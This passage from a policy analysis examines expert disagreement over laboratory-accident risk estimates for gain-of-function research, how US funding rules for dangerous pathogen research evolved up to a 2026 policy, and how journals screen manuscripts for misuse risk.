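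US records for 2004 to 2010 listed four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied that rate by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would lead to global spread, which gave a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Such a pandemic might infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They estimated the death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion, although their lowest inputs give about 17 million.

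Fouchier used the same records in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) and concluded that his laboratory would see an infection with onward spread less than once every 33 billion years. At the upper end of each range, the two results differ by a factor of roughly 40 million. Fouchier reached his figure by lowering the estimated risk in a series of steps, most of which Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

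| Fouchier's step | Cut in risk | His basis | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, of which the records had none, and count ten workers instead of one laboratory | About 14-fold | The accident records | He left out bacterial infections but kept the years of work in bacterial laboratories |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10-fold | An assumption | The figure is arbitrary |
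| Vaccination of staff | About 3-fold | Vaccine efficacy of 65% | For many pathogens, the records already reflect such protection |
| Prompt antiviral treatment | 5-fold | Drug efficacy of 80% | The same objection |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100-fold | An assumption drawing on earlier studies | Probably 5-fold to 8-fold, if treatment is prompt and works |
| Quarantine after exposure | 100-fold | Contacts fall from about 100 people to one or none | It works only if someone notices the exposure |
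| Adaptation of the virus to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | Weaker spread between ferrets than ordinary flu | The studies' original purpose was to predict spread in people |

The two cuts that each divide the risk by 100 contribute the most to the gap, a combined factor of 10,000. Both assume that an exposure happens inside Fouchier's laboratory and that someone notices it in time. He thought an unnoticed exposure was unlikely because staff inspect the equipment and electronic alarms monitor it. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three recent CDC accidents in which staff had moved dangerous material out of containment, wrongly believing it to be safe. This objection seriously weakens the estimate, because if workers fail to notice even one infection in ten, quarantine can reduce the overall risk by a factor of ten at most, however strictly the laboratory enforces it.

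The choice of starting figure also matters for policy. Klotz (2015) calculated the chance that at least one infection would escape into the community from 30 laboratories over a period that works out to ten years. The chance was 45% using the CDC accident rate and 0.03% using a rate derived from Fouchier's analysis.

The NIH later paid a firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment of gain-of-function research. The firm estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this research in the United States would start a pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That is still a fiftyfold range, though much narrower than the gap between the two sides in *mBio*. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), writing for the firm in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, called for more basic research on laboratory safety. Gryphon also judged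 deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, but estimates of misuse have less data behind them. An accident estimate can start from a count of infections and years of work, while no one has a comparable count of people who read a dangerous paper and tried to use it.

### The burden of proof

When evidence is this thin, the result often depends on who has to prove their case. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put the burden on the researchers. They cited the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics drawn up after the Second World War, and inferred that an experiment that endangers human life is justified only if its benefits offset the risk and no safer method could achieve them. The NSABB's presumption in favour of open communication puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict a paper.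 These rules can coexist because the first covers experiments and the second covers publication. But an expert who applies the first to a finished manuscript will ask the researchers to show that it is safe, while an expert who applies the second will ask the objectors to show that it is dangerous.

The *mBio* exchange contains a statistical version of the same dispute. The US records listed no accidental infections with viruses, and Fouchier took this to mean a rate below one in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.05%. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that when an event has not been observed in n observations, the usual 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/n. Even with Fouchier's denominator, which they considered too large, the upper limit would be about 0.15%, close to their original 0.2%. The record was therefore compatible with both the reassuring view and the alarming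 one. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that "rules of caution" should apply to unknown hazards with such grave consequences. Imperiale and Casadevall were more permissive, writing that every human activity that probes the unknown carries some risk and that people accept it for the sake of progress.

### What the experts stand to gain or lose

Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, analysed the bird flu affair as a principal–agent problem, in which one party hires another that knows more about the job and has aims of its own. The NIH and Fouchier both wanted to prepare for a pandemic. Fouchier also stood to gain from visibility and publication in a prestigious journal, while most of the danger, if there was any, fell on other people. Murdock and Koepsell presumed that he had some commercial interest too, because of his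 industry ties and patents.

Fouchier disclosed his NIH and European Union funding and a related patent in his 2015 letter. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a clear personal stake to direct any risk assessment. That is sensible, but it excludes many of the people who know the work best. Biosecurity specialists have interests too, since their field attracts more money and attention when officials take threats seriously. Murdock and Koepsell reasoned from economic theory and did not measure how much such interests affect anyone's judgement.

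An expert's interests are a reason to check an estimate carefully, but they do not make it wrong. Fouchier's tenfold reduction for safety equipment is arbitrary, and his point that US records do not separate types of laboratory is sound, regardless of his interests. Suspicion of bias can still do harm. Vogel reported that accusations of agenda-setting and conflicts of interest led intelligence analysts to doubt the NSABB's recommendations and made it harder for them to find expert advice they could trust.

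### Which disagreements new facts can remove

A literature search can largely establish what a text adds to the public record. Evidence can often help resolve disputes about a pathogen, too. Swazo recounts that the virologist Peter Palese thought the reported death rate for H5N1 was too high because doctors tested only severe cases, while Osterholm and a colleague defended the rate. Blood surveys of exposed populations could show who was right. Better reporting could help resolve disputes about accident rates, since the number of years worked in US level 3 laboratories was not public when Lipsitch and Inglesby made their estimate.

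Facts about skill are harder to obtain. The most direct way to learn whether a text is enabling would be to give it to people without special training and watch them try to use it, but nobody should do this with the most dangerous texts. Researchers can use harmless substitutes, but then experts may disagree about how good the substitute is. Evidence about attackers is often secret, and it goes out of date as groups and their tools change. Benefits usually become clearer only after the editor or funder has had to decide.

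Other disagreements would remain even if experts agreed on all the facts. Suppose Fouchier and his critics had both accepted a risk of one pandemic per million laboratory-years, with a toll of up to 1.4 billion deaths. Someone who multiplies the two figures gets an expected loss of up to 1,400 lives per laboratory per year, and may find that intolerable. Someone else may think a one-in-a-million chance is too small to justify stopping work that could save lives in a natural pandemic. Virologists can improve both estimates, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear for the benefit.

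## How do US research rules handle borderline cases?

When a US agency funds an experiment, it has to decide before the results are known how much risk the public should bear. The government has changed its test for these decisions several times since 2012. The first version relied on a list of dangerous agents. The current version, issued on 20 July 2026, relies on what experts would expect an experiment to produce, but it has no rule for cases where they disagree.

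### From a list to a prediction

Under the policy of March 2012, a project needed special review if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and officials could reasonably anticipate one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to spread. Reviewers then decided whether the project met the definition of dual use research of concern (DURC). If it did, the funding agency weighed the risks and benefits and could turn the project down. Epstein points out that both bird flu projects would have needed this review, because H5N1 was on the list and easier spread was among the effects. A second policy, in September 2014, kept the same definitions and also required federally funded institutions to oversee the work.

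Naming agents in advance soon left a gap in the rules. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a stricter framework for experiments that might help H5N1 spread between mammals. Around the same time, China reported deaths from a different bird flu, H7N9, which the framework did not cover. The department extended the framework in August, about four months after the Health Secretary had warned of a possible emergency. The H7N9 deaths alerted officials to the gap, but there would be no such deaths to alert them to a virus that existed only in a laboratory.

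In 2016 the NSABB proposed defining risky research by the properties of the pathogen it would produce, whatever organism the researchers started with. The government adopted this idea in 2017 in a separate framework for potential pandemic pathogens. An experiment that would enhance a pathogen needed review above the funding agency if the enhanced pathogen was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. If the reviewers rejected a project, the agency could not fund it.

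Projects also had to meet eight principles. The most important, according to Epstein, is that the new pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic. A laboratory that builds a virus that would never otherwise exist creates a danger without preparing anyone for a real outbreak.

Some researchers objected that nobody can know in advance what an experiment will produce, since otherwise there would be no reason to do it. Epstein answers that any rule for approving experiments beforehand has to rely on predictions, and that the only choice is whether those predictions are reasonable or unreasonable. He is right that reviewers have to predict, but they may still disagree about what an experiment will produce.

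### Four reviews in seven years

The department reviewed only four projects under the 2017 framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein compares the small number of reviews with a survey by Gillum and colleagues, who asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of 361 respondents, 63 said yes. Some may have worked at the same institution, but the answers still suggest that dozens of institutions were doing such research.

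Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work never reached the reviewers, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. The survey cannot show which explanation is correct. Its question was about research that "may" generate such a pathogen, while the framework covered pathogens that were "likely" to be dangerous, so a careful respondent could have said yes about a project that did not need review.

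The best-known borderline case was NIH-funded work on engineered bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided the work fell outside both the 2014 funding pause and the 2017 framework. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci denied it. According to Epstein, Paul used the term to mean any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean research that required the special review. Epstein thinks the NIH was entitled to its decision, given how much the test depended on subjective judgement.

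The NIH had also attached a condition to the Wuhan grant that required the laboratory to stop and report back if any of the engineered viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. This partly replaced a disputed prediction with a measurement. Experts could still argue about whether ten was the right number, and the NIH depended on the laboratory to report the result, but people looking at the same measurement would agree on whether the work had exceeded the limit.

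The 2024 policy combined the earlier rules and tried to make them clearer. It covered pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease, ended the exemptions for vaccine and surveillance research, and defined "reasonably anticipated" for the first time. It also dropped the principle that a new pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic, a change Epstein found hard to explain. COGR, an association of research universities, expected that institutions would have to evaluate substantially more projects.

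People on both sides of the debate were fairly positive about the policy. In the New York Times, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy's success would depend on how health officials interpreted it.

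They had little chance to do so, because the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and the White House issued Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The replacement came more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

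### The NIH's review of its own grants

The executive order also required agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research they were already funding. On 18 June 2025, the NIH gave grant holders until the end of the month to check their own projects for such research and said it would not accept requests for exceptions. NIH staff also searched, and soon disagreed with their leadership about what to look for.

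The NIH gave its version in a statement that OncoDaily reprinted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The agency said the director's office had asked the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had funded the bird flu work, for projects that "could potentially" meet the definition. Staff drew up a list but "inappropriately" judged which projects were really dangerous and removed the others. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that the projects could be temporarily paused.

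Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, described the same decision very differently. It cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had overruled agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they considered safe. By the group's count, at least 22 of the 40 or so suspended grants were for tuberculosis research. Twelve of these had been flagged for possibly making the bacterium resistant to treatment, but the group said most of the suspended studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system.

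In both accounts, the staff shortened the list and Memoli restored it. The dispute is over whether the staff should have judged the projects at all. The NIH's own instructions gave them some reason to think they should. The University of Maine quotes an NIH notice that ordered the suspension of projects "meeting the definition", and deciding whether a project meets a definition requires assessing it. The later statement described a broader search for anything that might meet the definition.

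Other critics complained that the list was too short. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that it contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who strongly opposes gain-of-function research, accused virology staff at the NIH of nullifying the order by leaving out dozens of projects on bird flu and coronaviruses. He inferred this from the omissions, and the staff may have read the definition more narrowly than he did. But together the complaints suggest that different parts of one agency applied the same words very differently.

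The pause, which NIH called temporary, was meant to last until the government had a policy for making final decisions. When the policy came a year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements.

### How the 2026 procedure works

The new policy replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The U.S. Government now refuses to fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work on a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that aims at, produces or carries "a substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes. If a project "could potentially" lead to one of those outcomes, an agency can fund it only after a national review body has considered it. Such projects are officially called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and most borderline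 cases will fall into this intermediate category.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Researcher | Decides whether the project falls into either category and attests to the answer in writing |
| Before applying, if it may do so | Researcher and institutional panel of at least five experts | Make an initial analysis of risks and benefits |
| While the agency considers a proposal | Funding agency | Checks the attestation and looks for risks the researcher missed |
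| If the agency may fund a potentially dangerous project | Researcher and institutional panel | Write a full risk–benefit assessment and a plan to prevent any prohibited research |
| National review | National review body | Advises the agency, within 90 days where practicable |
| Decision | Funding agency | Funds or rejects the project and sets conditions |
| During the project | Researcher and institutional panel | Review the plan at least once a year; the researcher stops work and reports within 24 hours if it may have become prohibited |
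| Every year | National review body | May audit up to 25% of negative attestations, and reports publicly on its recommendations |

The institutional panel, whose members cannot have a conflict of interest, works with the researcher on the assessment. The policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community, who would bear some of the risk of an accident. Institutions can decline, and at least one had already left them out under the earlier rules. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (January 2026) formed the panel from the university's biosafety committee but excluded that committee's community members.

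The national body must include experts in fields ranging from microbiology and medicine to ethics and law enforcement. The intelligence agencies must also have a chance to share what they know, which they did not have before the NSABB made its first recommendations in 2011. The policy describes the body as independent and bars its members from having conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up. Susan Ehrlich had wanted a commission separate from any department. Britschgi notes that putting oversight outside the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress.

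The body can only advise, whereas the 2017 reviewers could block a grant. An agency that funded a project against the body's advice would still have to maintain that the project was not prohibited, but the policy does not require it to explain its reasons publicly.

In a declared emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, the agency can request a review within 30 days, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. The review is meant to settle much of that question, so officials have to form a view on it before they can request the faster review.

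The penalties encourage researchers to declare too much. Someone who fails to recognise and report prohibited research can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, even if the dangerous result was unexpected. The audits also encourage this, because they cover only negative attestations, the statements that a project falls outside the two categories. Nobody checks whether a cautious researcher or panel has declared a harmless project potentially dangerous. Some scientists may also drop a borderline idea before writing a proposal, and the yearly reports will not record it.

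### What happens when experts split

Under the policy, "has the potential" means that people with relevant scientific expertise would "generally" expect the outcome to have "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen. Outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The wording is almost identical to the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated".

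This definition works well when experts broadly agree. It excludes far-fetched scenarios and prevents one alarmed reviewer from stopping a project that everyone else considers safe. But it sets no numerical threshold for a non-trivial likelihood and does not specify how many experts must share an expectation before they "generally" hold it.

Suppose ten virologists assess a proposal. Six put the chance of a dangerous outcome at one in a thousand, and four put it at one in twenty. A majority thinks the outcome is highly unlikely, which seems to clear the project. But the average estimate is about 2%, which many people would consider far from trivial if the outcome were a pandemic. The policy provides no way to choose between the majority view and the average.

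The standard also concerns the field as a whole, so a reviewer with an unusual opinion should arguably set that opinion aside and estimate what colleagues would expect. Two reviewers could then disagree about the experiment, about what other scientists think of it, or about which scientists have relevant expertise, since a virologist and a laboratory safety specialist may have quite different colleagues in mind.

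Another difficulty is that the policy defines "has the potential" but doesn't use the phrase in either of its two main categories. The prohibited category depends on a "substantial risk", and the reviewable one on what "could potentially" happen. The policy defines neither expression. If "could potentially" has its everyday meaning, it includes unlikely outcomes that the definition of "has the potential" would exclude. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) called the distinction between the two categories "ambiguous as written". That distinction determines whether a project can receive money.

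Reviewers also have to judge whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", which under the policy can include an information hazard. If the research would contribute to medical countermeasures, they should weigh those consequences against the benefits. An experiment could therefore pass or fail depending on how dangerous its publication might be, or how soon a vaccine might follow. The new body will have only a proposal to judge these matters from, whereas the majority and minority of the NSABB had finished manuscripts when they disagreed about very similar ones in 2012.

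The policy sets no voting rule for the institutional panels or the national body. Neither has to record dissent, and researchers have no right of appeal. The national body may still adopt such rules, because the policy lets it write its own charter, procedures and criteria. The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the national body. They must also give institutions guidance on review standards, but one passage of the policy sets the deadline at 17 November and another at mid-January 2027. As of early December, neither a charter nor the guidance appears to be public. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused.

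The yearly reports may not reveal much about disagreements either. They must cover the body's recommendations, but they could omit vote counts and dissenting arguments, both of which the NSABB published in 2012. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor, told Britschgi that people argued during the drafting over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

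Congress has considered a more explicit rule in the Risky Research Review Act. The bill, published by the Office of Rep. Morgan Griffith, would let a board add new categories of high-risk research by majority vote and require the board to publish them. This would settle who can extend the list and how, but the board would still have to decide whether a particular experiment fits a category.

### Lists or judgement

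The 2026 policy mixes list-based and risk-based approaches, although the government describes it as a shift from the first to the second. The list of agents is gone, but the seven outcomes are close to the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Reviewers now have to judge the possible harm to society for any biological agent, a judgment that was largely made in advance under the old list.

A researcher can check in minutes whether an agent is on a list, and two universities checking the same agent will get the same answer. This makes the rules more predictable and violations easier to prove. But the old policies still required some judgement, since reviewers had to anticipate the effects of the research and apply the definition of DURC.

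The broader test can cover dangers that are not on any list, including synthetic agents. It also explicitly bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Epstein had warned that the 2024 policy could miss a new pathogen designed from scratch. The drawback is that reviewers must also consider ordinary work on familiar diseases. A study of how tuberculosis resists drugs can look like an attempt to cure the disease or a step towards a resistant strain, and in 2025 the NIH's staff and leadership treated such studies differently.

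Supporters think the danger justifies the wider reach. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the health department praised the policy. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in an article quoted by Nextgov that some research is "too risky to pursue", and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for assessing the rest. Accountability is an advantage of the new system, because under the 2017 framework only four projects reached the reviewers and few people had to explain why the others did not.

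ASM supports strong oversight but expects the broad definitions and severe penalties to hold back work that protects the public from infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning useful research. Gronvall went further, saying in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases. She offered no evidence of that intention in the article, but the penalties could have this effect even if officials didn't intend it.

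Lipsitch's reaction is harder for supporters to dismiss, because he has campaigned for tighter controls for years. He said that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". He was complaining about uncertainty, which better guidance could reduce. A single national body may also be more consistent than separate departments, especially if it explains its decisions. The policy allows the White House to compare a sample of studies for consistency across agencies, but does not require it to.

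Worked examples would help too, and earlier rules had some. In 2016 the NSABB named three kinds of research that would generally not need extra review, including surveillance and vaccine production, but said that any experiment with a dangerous enough product would still need it. The 2017 guidance turned two of these examples into exemptions, and the 2024 policy made them examples again. The 2026 policy has no comparable list, so a tuberculosis researcher who wants to know whether a routine drug-resistance study counts will have to wait for the guidance.

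## How do journals screen papers for misuse risk?

Journal editors judge an experiment once its results are ready to publish, whereas funders judge it before it is done. The editors' usual test, which dates from 2003, is whether the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs the potential benefit to society. If it does, the editor should change the paper or hold it back.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose journals receive many papers on dangerous pathogens, urged the National Academy of Sciences to convene publishers, scientists, security experts and officials, who met in Washington on 9 January 2003. The next day, a separate meeting of editors, scientists and officials led to the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reported that the statement was released that February in Denver,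 where ASM's president asked all journals to adopt it.

The statement's 32 signatories included journal editors, working scientists, an official of the American Library Association, and staff of the White House science office and the Department of Energy, though accounts usually credit it to 32 journal editors. Thomas Inglesby signed as editor of a biosecurity journal, and nine years later he opposed publication of Fouchier's bird flu paper.

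The signatories agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, but admitted they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". They also promised to publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. These commitments conflict in the hardest cases, because an attacker may need the same details as another laboratory. The statement gives no guidance on how likely the harm must be or how to measure the benefit, and it left journals to design their own procedures, so two careful editors could apply the test to the same paper and reach opposite decisions.

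### From the author's declaration to the editor's decision

Screening often starts with the author. Under the publisher Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (DURC), authors should disclose whether any regulations require them to treat their study as potential DURC. If so, they should name the authority that approved the work and give the approval's reference number. This takes the journal almost no work, but an author in a country without such regulations has nothing to declare.

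The journal's staff then look for problems that the author missed or left out. *Biorisk Management Case Study* describes two parallel checks at ASM's journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of agents on a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. People also answer a set of questions about the manuscript's potential for misuse, which can catch a paper that contains none of the listed words. The editor-in-chief examines any flagged manuscript and may pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB.

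Few journals have enough in-house expertise to assess misuse risk alone. According to Holtcamp, *Environmental Health Perspectives* started checking manuscripts in 2009 and tells authors that its editors will seek outside advice if they are worried. Springer can also send a manuscript to reviewers whose only task is to assess the risk of misuse. The editor can then publish the paper, ask for changes or decline it. Springer also reserves the right to correct, retract or remove a paper after publication, although this does little about copies readers have already saved.

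When reviewers disagree, the journal decides. *The dual use of research ethics committees* says publishers hold "the final decisive power" over whether results appear. The 2003 statement leaves the judgement to "an editor", and Springer treats its experts' views as advice. Neither document contains a voting rule, so if two reviewers want a passage removed and a third sees no danger in it, the editor can side with either view, as in ordinary peer review.

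This arrangement is quick, and an editor can weigh the reviewers' arguments instead of counting votes. But editors also want to publish striking results, and outsiders seldom learn that the reviewers disagreed. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* recommends that more journals bring in experts from several disciplines and publish the reviewers' comments with the paper. Readers would then see the objections, as they could when the NSABB published its minority's reasons in 2012. The comments would need careful editing, though, because a reviewer who explains exactly which passage is dangerous also points it out to attackers.

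Many editors dislike this responsibility. In an October 2015 letter, *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, Nightingale recalled that editors at a 2008 international meeting were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and wanted others to review the work at every stage from conception onwards. The 2014 US policy, in effect from September 2015, partly met this request, but only for work on its listed agents.

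### How rarely journals flag a paper

The best-known figures come from two large publishers. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that after adopting the 2003 guidance, ASM's journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts (about one in 5,300) for extra biosecurity review. Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008. It identified 28 (about one in 2,600) as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason.

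Funders' figures were similar. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific grounds. Rappert concluded that formal civilian reviews since 2003 had apparently never found that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits.

A survey of 127 editors-in-chief found that none had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone, but Nightingale pointed to an editor at the 2008 meeting whose journal had rejected two papers, one about smallpox and one about anthrax. The smallpox paper's author had refused to make the changes the editor wanted, and another journal later published it.

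Rejections also measure only part of what screening does. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have on several occasions persuaded authors to remove or change details. These papers still count as published, even though the review may have removed the most dangerous part.

### Rappert's explanation

Rappert, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues that the reviews are set up in a way that makes them unlikely to find anything, so he does not take the low numbers as proof that biology is safe.

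One reason is that reviewers consider papers individually. Science is cumulative, so an author can nearly always reply that earlier work had already suggested the result. Rappert's example is a 2001 mousepox study that caused alarm because it might have pointed to ways of making related viruses deadlier. The Australian scientists argued that other people's earlier work, and their own later work, had similar implications, but those studies attracted little attention. Ten papers could together provide a dangerous capability without any one of them seeming to add much. Rappert would review whole lines of research, and would do so earlier. The reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus, for instance, followed a long series of funded and published studies, so officials could have examined the programme well before the last manuscripts reached a journal.

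The process also depends on people who may not recognise a problem. Many studies have found that few scientists think about how others could misuse their work, and the ones who do think about it have a stake in publishing. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six said worries about bioterrorism had changed what they studied, whom they worked with or how they communicated. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, so the true share could be much lower. Rappert takes the answers as a sign of concern that formal reviews don't record. They could equally mean that some scientists drop or tone down risky work before submitting it, which would explain why editors see few dangerous papers.

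His most persuasive point is that reviewers generally assume research is beneficial but expect evidence that it is dangerous. That requires estimating the chance that unknown people will use a result for an unspecified weapon at an unspecified time, and there is no accepted method for doing so. Identifying a danger can even make a paper look more valuable, since defenders may want to study the threat. Under these assumptions, the 2003 test will favour publishing almost every paper, whether or not it is dangerous.

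Finally, nobody systematically collects the results of these reviews, so journals have little chance to learn from one another's decisions or to find out whether they are flagging too many papers or too few.

### The case that little is dangerous

A simpler explanation is that very few papers would help anyone build a weapon. Springer expects the risks of an otherwise acceptable paper to outweigh its benefits "only very rarely". The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) notes that there had been no public reports of serious biosecurity incidents in the United States since the anthrax letters of 2001. This is only partly reassuring, because attacks are so rare that a long period without one would be likely even if journals had published several dangerous papers, and a secret weapons programme would not disclose which papers it had used.

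Two reviews of NIH research, both described by Holtcamp, are more informative because reviewers deliberately looked for problems. In one, reviewers read 3,444 progress summaries from 2009 and initially flagged 2.9% for dual-use potential. In the other, reviewers read 734 documents that researchers had submitted to a biosafety committee between 2004 and 2008. They initially flagged 1.6% as possible DURC, but decided after a closer look that nobody could readily use any of the data or products to harm the public.

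The initial flag rates were at least 40 times as high as Nature Publishing Group's, which suggests that journals would find more if they searched harder. Part of the gap must come from the material, since a biosafety committee sees a larger share of risky work than a general biology journal does. But the second review ended with no dangerous studies, which is consistent with the simpler explanation.

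Rappert reasonably answers that the number of flags should have grown, because the United States increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001 and this is the kind of work most likely to raise concerns. How much it should have grown depends on the definition, and most biodefence studies may not be "directly" open to misuse in the NSABB's sense. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the dual-use label had failed to mark out clearly which research needs extra scrutiny, so a low count may also reflect confusion about what to count.

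Published flagging rates cannot settle the argument because they don't include an independent check of the manuscripts that were not flagged. The available evidence suggests that journals miss many papers that deserve a second look, but very few that they should have stopped. Even so, one serious mistake could outweigh thousands of correct decisions.

### Which journals have a policy

Many journals have had no procedure to follow. Resnik and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 life science journals and got 155 replies. Only 12 of these journals (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. Holtcamp reports that one editor had handled such papers without ever having heard the term "dual use".

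Hurst and Bobier later compared the editorial policies of leading journals and found that about half of the life sciences journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of the AI journals. Resnik's figure of 7.7% came from a random sample, so the difference does not show that journals in general have improved. Big journals may be more likely to have a policy because they have more staff and receive more of the striking papers that cause trouble. The low figure for AI journals may matter less than it seems, since much AI research first appears in preprints and conference papers. But an AI journal that does receive a risky biology paper may have nobody who can recognise the risk.

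Resnik and colleagues wanted more journals to adopt policies on misuse risk. Rappert objected that they had assumed such policies were useful without finding out what the resulting reviews achieved. He has a point, because ASM had a formal process and used it on three of 16,000 manuscripts. But a policy at least tells a worried reviewer whom to contact, which few would otherwise know.

WHO's more recent *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a meeting on 30 September 2025 at which journal editors and representatives of major publishers and one preprint publisher compared their practices. They relied on the familiar author declarations, expert review and procedures for referring difficult cases upwards. They also discussed familiar problems, including researchers who do not know the risks and definitions that differ between organisations. AI and other new technologies have made the assessments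 harder. The participants wanted more consistent assessment methods, reviewers with expertise in emerging fields, and better management of sensitive data and computer code, which can contain hazards that an editor who reads only the manuscript may miss.

Consistency matters because authors can take a rejected paper to another journal, as the author of the smallpox paper did. If nine out of ten editors would refuse a paper, the tenth can still publish it, so disagreement among editors tends to end in publication. Stricter rules at a few leading journals do little to prevent this. Journals still lack a common standard for applying the test in the 2003 statement. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, an August 2026 article, recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies help develop criteria for removing details or delaying their release.

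### Milk and horsepox

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a paper that modelled an attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. The researchers wanted to show how to protect the supply, but the Department of Health and Human Services feared that an attacker could use the same analysis and asked the journal not to publish it. The journal published it anyway and argued in an accompanying editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open scientific inquiry makes people safer in the end.

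The journal's editor, Nicholas Cozzarelli, had signed the 2003 statement, and the journal applied its test. The journal and the government weighed the same harm against the same benefit but reached different conclusions. The benefit depended on whether dairies and regulators would act on the warning before an attacker did, which is hard to judge from the manuscript. The government may have known more about attackers, but the journal was free to refuse its request.

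In the second paper, published in 2018, Noyce and colleagues reported that they had constructed infectious horsepox virus. Horsepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the work would make smallpox easier to recreate. According to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, a US drug company had paid for the research, so the American rules for government-funded work did not apply. The virus already existed by the time a journal considered the manuscript, so the editors could only limit what readers learned about the method.

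*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists the horsepox paper with the 1918 virus and bird flu papers as disputes that ended in publication. Imperiale and Casadevall also found that when a paper might help someone make a virus more dangerous, editors have almost always published it in full, usually after asking the authors for more detail about their safety and security measures. Editors have often added an editorial about the scientific value of the work, as the milk paper's editors did. These editorials explain why the journal chose to publish, but they may leave out the best argument against publication.

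### Screening preprints with language models

Authors can avoid journal screening by posting a preprint. Musunuri and colleagues warn that this removes a safeguard, although they are uncertain how reliably peer review catches dual-use risks. *Preprinting Microbiology* had called for preprint servers to adopt the kind of transparent screening that microbiology journals use. This is difficult because servers attract authors by being fast, and careful expert review takes time.

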